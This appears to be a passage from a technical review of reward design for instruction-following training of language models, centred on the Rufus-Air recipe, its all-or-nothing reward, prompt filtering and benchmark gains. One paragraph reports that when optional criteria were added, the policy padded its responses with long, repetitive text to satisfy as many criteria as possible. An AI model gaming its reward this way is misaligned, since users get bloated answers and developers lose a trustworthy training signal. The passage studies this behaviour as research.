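*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a full training recipe for an open model with 106 billion parameters. One of its eight stages trains the model to follow instructions, using 14,000 single requests and 13,000 conversations. A program checks all of the two to six hard requirements in each single request. The conversations average 2.7 criteria each, checked by either a program or a language model.

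The policy earns a positive reward only if its response meets every criterion. Training uses GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows the results before and after this stage, in percent. MultiChallenge tests how well models follow instructions in long conversations.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (policy test) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
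| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |

This reward hides more than a weighted sum does, because a response that misses one requirement earns the same as one that misses six. The policy still improved a great deal, so training can work even when the reward doesn't reveal which requirement failed. The results are compatible with the other part of the combination claim, about crowding out, but Chang and colleagues don't compare this reward with one that gives partial credit.

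They also chose prompts to suit an all-or-nothing reward, removing those that the policy already solved more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model couldn't solve in four attempts. Larger groups also help. If a policy succeeds on 10% of its attempts, all 16 responses in a group fail only 19% of the time, far less often than in the groups of five that Ren and colleagues used.

Chang and colleagues include only criteria that a response must meet. When they added optional ones, for a total of about ten per prompt, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses to cover as many criteria as possible. With only the necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter. They describe this from experience and give no figures for the version with optional criteria.

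The recipe uses an ordinary scalar reward model only in the last stage, to improve open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues excluded instruction-following prompts from that stage because the reward model "could not reliably assess complex constraint satisfaction". When they tried a collection of more complex prompts, the reward rose slowly and instruction following got worse. This agrees with the poor results of scalar reward models on tests of precise instructions.

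Training on an unfiltered collection of simpler prompts also noticeably weakened instruction following. Chang and colleagues removed examples with missing or degenerate responses and trained the final model on the remaining prompts. During this final stage, the score on IFBench (policy test) rose from 80.0% to 80.7%, and the win rate on difficult requests in Arena-Hard rose from 83% to 89%. Training on a single learned score therefore doesn't necessarily weaken instruction following, and the effect seems to depend on the choice of prompts.

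Chang and colleagues don't report scores for open-ended answers immediately before and after the instruction-following stage, so their results would not show any loss of quality in those answers. This gap is important because Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on program checks made ordinary answers worse.

AM-Thinking-v1 also uses an all-or-nothing reward for requirements checked by a program, and He and colleagues at Meta preferred one after comparing it with partial credit. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum and, in one version, add a general preference score. All these methods check requirements separately and then give the policy one number per response. Their adoption shows that developers found them workable, but they may also choose a reward because it is cheap, easy to debug or suited to the available data.
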